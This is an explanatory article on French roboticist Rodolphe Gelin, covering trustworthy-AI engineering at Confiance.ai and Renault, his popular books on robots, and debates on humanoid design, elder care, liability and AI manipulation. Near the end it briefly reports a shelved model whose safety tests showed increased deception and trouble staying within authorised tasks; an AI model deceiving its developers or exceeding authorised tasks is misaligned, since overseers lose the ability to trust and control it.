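
In *AI engineering to deploy reliable AI in industry* (2023), Mattioli, Gelin and six others widened the subject by proposing a single engineering process for the whole life of an AI system. The process covers both the AI component and the larger system around it, whether the requirements come from regulation or from concerns about reliability. For the pedestrian detector, the component is the network, and the system is the car with its camera, brakes and driver.

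The 2021 slides had already described the kind of steps this involves. Engineers describe the conditions in which the car will operate, then set requirements for the car, the network and the training data. They collect and label the data and check them for gaps and bias. After training the network, they test it alone and then in the car, because a detector that finds pedestrians reliably may still be too slow for the car to brake in time. Once the car is on the road, they watch for changes that make the old data obsolete.

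Thales has since developed a similar idea. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* describes a W, in which the first V is for designing a reliable algorithm.

### What Confiance.ai left behind

In March 2024 the partners opened their methods and many of their tools to outside engineers and researchers. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports that Renault's weld inspection was the first case on which they had evaluated the method from end to end. By the end, the partners had produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools and applied them to about a dozen industrial cases, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). IRT SystemX's *Designing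 trustworthy AI-based systems* (2025) describes two of these tools that deal with training data. Pixano helps people label images, and DebiAI looks for bias and compares models.

The programme ended in 2024. The association, founded in Brussels in September 2025, now maintains its methods and tools. That year IRT SystemX ran a public competition on weld inspection with Renault's support, offering €8,000 in prizes (*Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai*, 2025). Entrants had to classify welds from production-line photos. The organisers also scored how well each entry dealt with uncertainty, disturbances, unfamiliar images and gradual changes in the data.

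The combined trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions, but it mixes several measures and does not show how many bad welds the system would miss. According to *Renault Welding inspection*, the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's page about the same case, a human operator still checks the welds because of the legal responsibility for users' safety. Neither the foundation nor IRT SystemX reports that Renault's quality managers have accepted the system for critical welds.

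A successor project began in June 2026. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) describes four years of planned work on generative AI and on hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with physical models or logical rules. The partners will also adapt the Confiance.ai methods to the European Union's AI Act. They expect the Act's rules for high-risk systems to apply from August 2027. Their first test cases include air traffic and ship routes. Renault is not among the six initial industrial partners, but others can still join.

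## Books, talks and public views on robots and AI

Gelin has written at least six books for general readers. The first two are hard to date because Goldsmiths gives only English versions of their titles, "Robot, Friend or Enemy?" and "How can Reality be Virtual?", and no years. The second may date from the period when he managed virtual reality teams at the CEA.

*Le robot, meilleur ami de l'homme ?* (Gelin, 2015), or "The robot, man's best friend?", may be an expanded version of the first. The titles are very similar, and the book belongs to a series whose name means "the bigger little apples of knowledge". Gelin wonders why anyone would ask whether a collection of metal and plastic parts with motors, sensors and a computer is a friend or an enemy. He blames science fiction, where robots may be kind or threatening but are always at least as intelligent as people. As a result, everyone seems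 to know what robots will be like in several decades, but hardly anyone knows what they are like now.

He wrote his next two books with Olivier Guilhem, the legal director of Aldebaran and then of SoftBank Robotics. They were *Le robot est-il l'avenir de l'homme ?* (Gelin and Guilhem, 2016), "Is the robot the future of man?", and *L'intelligence artificielle, avec ou contre nous ?* (Gelin and Guilhem), "Artificial intelligence, with us or against us?". The second probably came out around the end of 2020, as its latest figures are from October of that year. Both belong to a pocket series meant to open public debates. Gelin was at Renault by the time *Dernières nouvelles de l'IA* (Gelin, 2022), "The latest news on AI", came out. He wrote it alone, and it explains how self-driving cars, face recognition and machine translation work, and where research is heading.

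The subjects of Gelin's talks changed with his jobs. In September 2016 he was due to speak about robotics at a business conference in Austin, Texas. In September 2024, according to Artefact, his subject was "Setting up and adopting Trusted AI", in a 20-minute session with speakers from the aerospace group Safran and the industrial gas company Air Liquide.

### Why a home robot should look human

On 24 May 2012 Gelin, who was then leading the Romeo project, took part in a debate at the École des Mines in Paris about a robotics issue of the journal *Annales des Mines*. He argued for giving robots a human shape because it should let them fit in homes, which are built for people, and because it makes talking to them natural.

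He and Guilhem narrowed the first reason in their 2016 book. They accepted that a machine built for one or two tasks does not need to be a humanoid, according to *Rodolphe Gelin, Olivier Guilhem, Le robot est-il l'avenir de l'homme ?* (Dolbeau-Bandin, 2018), a review in the French journal *Quaderni*. The human shape is useful when engineers do not know in advance what people will want the robot to do. Doors, stairs, cupboards and kitchen tools suit the human body, so a robot with that shape could in principle use all of them.

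A robot can have a human shape without having human abilities. In *Gigaom Talks with Rodolphe Gelin about Robotics* (Reese, 2016), Gelin said that no available motor could match human muscles, and that the support the skeleton gives was also very hard to copy. Pepper has a head and two arms, but it cannot climb stairs. The general-purpose argument therefore applies to a robot that Gelin's company had not managed to build.

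His second reason has better support, because people do talk to humanoid robots without instruction. But the human shape also leads them to expect better conversation than Pepper could provide.

Gelin did not want robots to pass for people. He told Reese that SoftBank Robotics believed "robots should look like robots" and contrasted its machines with robots that have artificial skin, like wax figures. The company wanted people to find its robots approachable.

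### The walking stick

Gelin also argued in 2012 that a robot should be a comfort before it becomes a need, as the walking stick was. Many people once carried a stick because it was elegant. When they grew old and began to lean on it, they were already used to it, and it did not mark them out as frail.

The sociologist Gérard Dubey spoke at the same debate and published a written version of his talk, *Les défis anthropologiques de la robotique personnelle* (Dubey, 2013). Dubey writes that engineers developed robots for minefields, contaminated nuclear sites and car assembly lines, where people cannot go or cannot match a machine's strength and speed. It makes sense there to think of people in terms of their limits. He objects that engineers carry this thinking into the home without noticing, and so design for a failing user who passively waits for a machine to make up for what he cannot do.

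He had seen the results in a French project from 2007 to 2011. Its partners designed a mobile robot for people living at home with Alzheimer's disease or similar difficulties. It was supposed to offer them mental exercises and let a remote service check on them, but many did not want it. One said you would have to be really ill to use it, or very short of friends or family. Another found it interesting but thought it was for people at the end of their lives. Dubey concluded that they objected less to the robot's novelty than to the picture of decline it gave them.

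He also worried that a new machine moving around the house could disturb the routines and familiar surroundings that people with Alzheimer's rely on to compensate for a failing memory, and that it could isolate them. Most of the situations the designers imagined involved only a robot and a patient, so they concentrated on surveillance, such as checking whether the person had fallen or was conscious. Dubey links memory loss to the feeling that one is no longer useful or expected by anyone, which surveillance does not address.

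The walking-stick argument is a good answer to the complaint about decline. If healthy people of 50 commonly own robots, owning one at 80 is not embarrassing. Getting a robot earlier might also reduce the disturbance to routines, because a robot that has been in the house for ten years is already familiar. But the robot would have to last that long, and SoftBank stopped making Pepper after six or seven years.

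The argument also depends on people wanting a robot before they need one. A stick is cheap and works from the first day, whereas Pepper was expensive, and few of the businesses that rented it planned to renew their contracts.

The analogy with a stick fails when it comes to isolation, because a stick helps its owner go out and see people, whereas a robot that fetches things, gives reminders and raises the alarm may give relatives a reason to visit less. This could happen whether the owner first bought the robot for comfort or out of need. The older people who lived with a Pepper for a week saw it as a link with family and friends, which is mildly encouraging, but a week is too short to show whether relatives visit less often.

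Dubey wanted designers to start from what people can still do. His example was sign language, a new way of communicating that deaf people created instead of simply trying to meet the hearing world's norm. A walking stick arguably meets this standard too, because the person still has to walk, but a robot that brings everything to someone's armchair doesn't meet it.

### From fear to impatience

Gelin was more optimistic about acceptance because, as he told The Disruptory in 2016, he had seen people who feared a robot that was too intelligent end up asking for a cleverer one. He and Guilhem were similarly optimistic in their book that year. They recommended curiosity and openness, and expected people to adapt to robots' signals as they got to know the robots.

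This is plausible for the fear he describes, which comes from films and fades when people see a robot mishear a simple question. But he was talking largely about people who met Pepper in supermarkets and railway stations, and those who stopped to try it were probably the more curious ones. The people in Dubey's project refused for a different reason. They disliked what needing a robot would imply about their health, and getting to know the robot better would not obviously change that.

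### Four capacities and no feelings

In the 2016 book, Gelin and Guilhem define a robot by a combination of four capacities:

- **Versatility:** it can do several kinds of task.
- **Interaction:** it can communicate with people.
- **Autonomy in decisions:** it can adapt what it does to the situation.
- **Learning:** it can improve from experience.

This demanding definition would exclude the type of workstation Gelin had worked on at the CEA, which ran stored movements and did not learn. It would also exclude many factory arms, although he and Guilhem discuss industrial robots at length in the same book. The definition better describes what Aldebaran was trying to make.

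Gelin and Guilhem also describe a social robot that detects a person's emotions and responds with suitable words, gestures or expressions. The robot only simulates emotions, but as the simulation improves, people will come to believe that it returns their affection. Dolbeau-Bandin mixes in other researchers' ideas in this part of her summary, so the warning about affection may not be entirely Gelin and Guilhem's. In practice, the emotion-detection software that researchers tried with older people at the Broca hospital was right half the time at best.

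Gelin took a similar view of consciousness, telling Reese that a chess machine would not become conscious however much computing power it had. He argued that a robot does what it is programmed to do, so it could be conscious only if a programmer had designed it that way. If something like consciousness appeared by accident, it would be a glitch for the designer to find and correct. He also doubted that anyone would want a conscious robot, because the purpose of consciousness might be to give the robot a moral sense, and people may not want a machine judging what they do.

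The argument's weak point is its premise that a robot does only what someone has programmed. Learning is one of the four capacities in Gelin's own definition, and engineers do not write out the behaviour of a system that learns. He later dealt with this difficulty at Renault. A designer could therefore produce a property without intending it, and might not recognise it as a glitch. This does not make a robot conscious, and Gelin may well be right that computing power alone is not enough for consciousness.

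### The robot as property

Gelin and Guilhem describe a robot as legally a piece of property, like a computer or a car. It cannot be responsible for an accident because its actions have a human origin. They were describing the law as it stood, but this reasoning also counts against giving robots a legal status of their own. Some machines already had special rules. French orders of 2012 covered drones, and a law of August 2015 permitted trials of self-driving vehicles and allowed for a suitable system of liability.

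Treating a robot as property means that the robot itself is not responsible for harm, but it leaves open who is. If a home robot learns a new route from its owner and then knocks over a visitor, the maker, the software developer and the owner all had some part in it, but none of them chose the movement that caused the fall. Gelin and Guilhem answered that makers, sellers, buyers and users should think about their responsibilities together. This is rather thin legal advice, though it suited a short book for the general public.

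In November 2016 Gelin, then chief scientific officer of SoftBank Robotics, sat on the jury for a law thesis at Toulouse, *L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique* ("Raising robots to legal life"; Guegan, 2016).

### A friendly review with several complaints

Dolbeau-Bandin, a communications researcher at the University of Caen, praised the 2016 book as a simple and complete overview. She thought it helped readers view the supposed superpowers of intelligent robots with some detachment. She mostly criticized what it left out.

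She wanted more on science fiction, because the robots people know from novels and films affect whether they accept real ones. This criticism of the 2016 book is fair, but Gelin had made the same point in his 2015 book. She also regretted that the 2016 book did not discuss sex robots. Most of their designers are men, and she asked whether the machines would reflect only men's view of the world, and of women in particular.

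Her most serious complaint was that Gelin and Guilhem paid too little attention to what different users want from a robot, which might be mental stimulation or just a reassuring presence. She also thought they said too little about machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, that collect personal data without their owners' knowledge. Both men worked for a company that sold robots with cameras and microphones, so readers had good reason to want more on this. Gelin and Guilhem did foresee companies using robots to get to know people better and sell them the right product at the right moment. She understood their position as moderate, with regulation that would not hold back research.

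### A white book and a black book

Selling the right product at the right moment became a much bigger theme in *L'intelligence artificielle, avec ou contre nous ?*. The book has two halves of about 150 pages each, a "white book" and a "black book" of AI. The black book, named after the French term for an indictment (*livre noir*), covers AI's flaws and harmful uses. Its chapter on freedom and free will opens with the claim that AI will probably never have a will of its own that is hostile to humans. But Gelin and Guilhem think AI is already a terribly effective tool for limiting people's freedom to think and act. They compare the user to an explorer in quicksand, who sinks further with every movement.

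Gelin and Guilhem begin their argument with filter bubbles. People tend to like what resembles them. A social network records what they visit, who their friends are and which photos they like, and uses this to choose what they see next. This is useful for music, but irritating when shoe advertisements continue for a week after the purchase. It becomes serious when the software removes anything that might annoy the user, so that a hunter, for example, never comes across a group that protects rabbits. Gelin and Guilhem connect this to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of group polarisation, in which a group adopts more radical positions than its members hold individually, and argue that users who meet only people who agree with them push each other towards more radical views.

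Nudges affect what people do about the content that filtering lets them see. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, exploiting people's mental biases without forcing them. It can be harmless, such as encouragement to take the stairs instead of the lift, but it can also keep someone on an app longer by offering more points to win. AI can choose who receives a message, and the nudge adapts the message so that this person acts on it.

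Gelin and Guilhem's main political example is Cambridge Analytica, a British firm active in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election. They say its tools influenced many people's votes, but give no measurement. They also cite an Oxford University count in which the number of countries with disinformation campaigns rose from 28 in 2017 to 70 in 2019. The count does not measure how many people changed their minds.

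Deepfakes let a manipulator invent evidence as well as select it. The software can replace one person's face or voice with another's. In March 2019, fraudsters cloned the voice of the head of a German energy group and persuaded its British subsidiary to pay them nearly €220,000.

The chapter predicts that AI will make influence campaigns cheaper and remove the language barriers that used to give some protection. Events in 2026 partly support this. AI made the material easier to produce, but it still had to reach people and convince them. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes Russian operators who used the chatbot to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them. But the operators also ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and the Iranian operators' AI-written comments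 on social media attracted little attention.

The claim about hostile will is harder to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had fallen short in its safety tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is not evidence of hostility, so it does not contradict Gelin and Guilhem's prediction. But they treat the danger mainly as people using a tool against other people, which leaves out a model that misleads its own developers without hating humans.

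### The singularity in 2045

Gelin has commented on superhuman AI only in passing. In his 2016 interview with Ferrein and Steinbauer about robot football, he reminded them of RoboCup's goal of beating the best human team by 2050. He said that with "the singularity expected in 2045", robots would become cleverer than people five years before they became better at football. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and advances beyond human control or prediction. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the 2045 date, and Gelin repeated it without arguing for it.

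His books do not make him a specialist in catastrophic AI risk either. The 2016 book has a chapter on attitudes to technology, which describes other people's opinions more than it argues about the risk. These range from those of transhumanists, who hope to overcome human suffering through science, to those of neo-Luddites, who consider technological progress dangerous. Gelin and Guilhem place the Future of Life Institute, which studies the consequences of AI, among the moderates.

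Forecasters now expect superhuman AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). AI outperforming people, as these forecasts describe, is not quite the same as a singularity. If they are right, robots will have been cleverer than people for about two decades by RoboCup's 2050 match, rather than five years.
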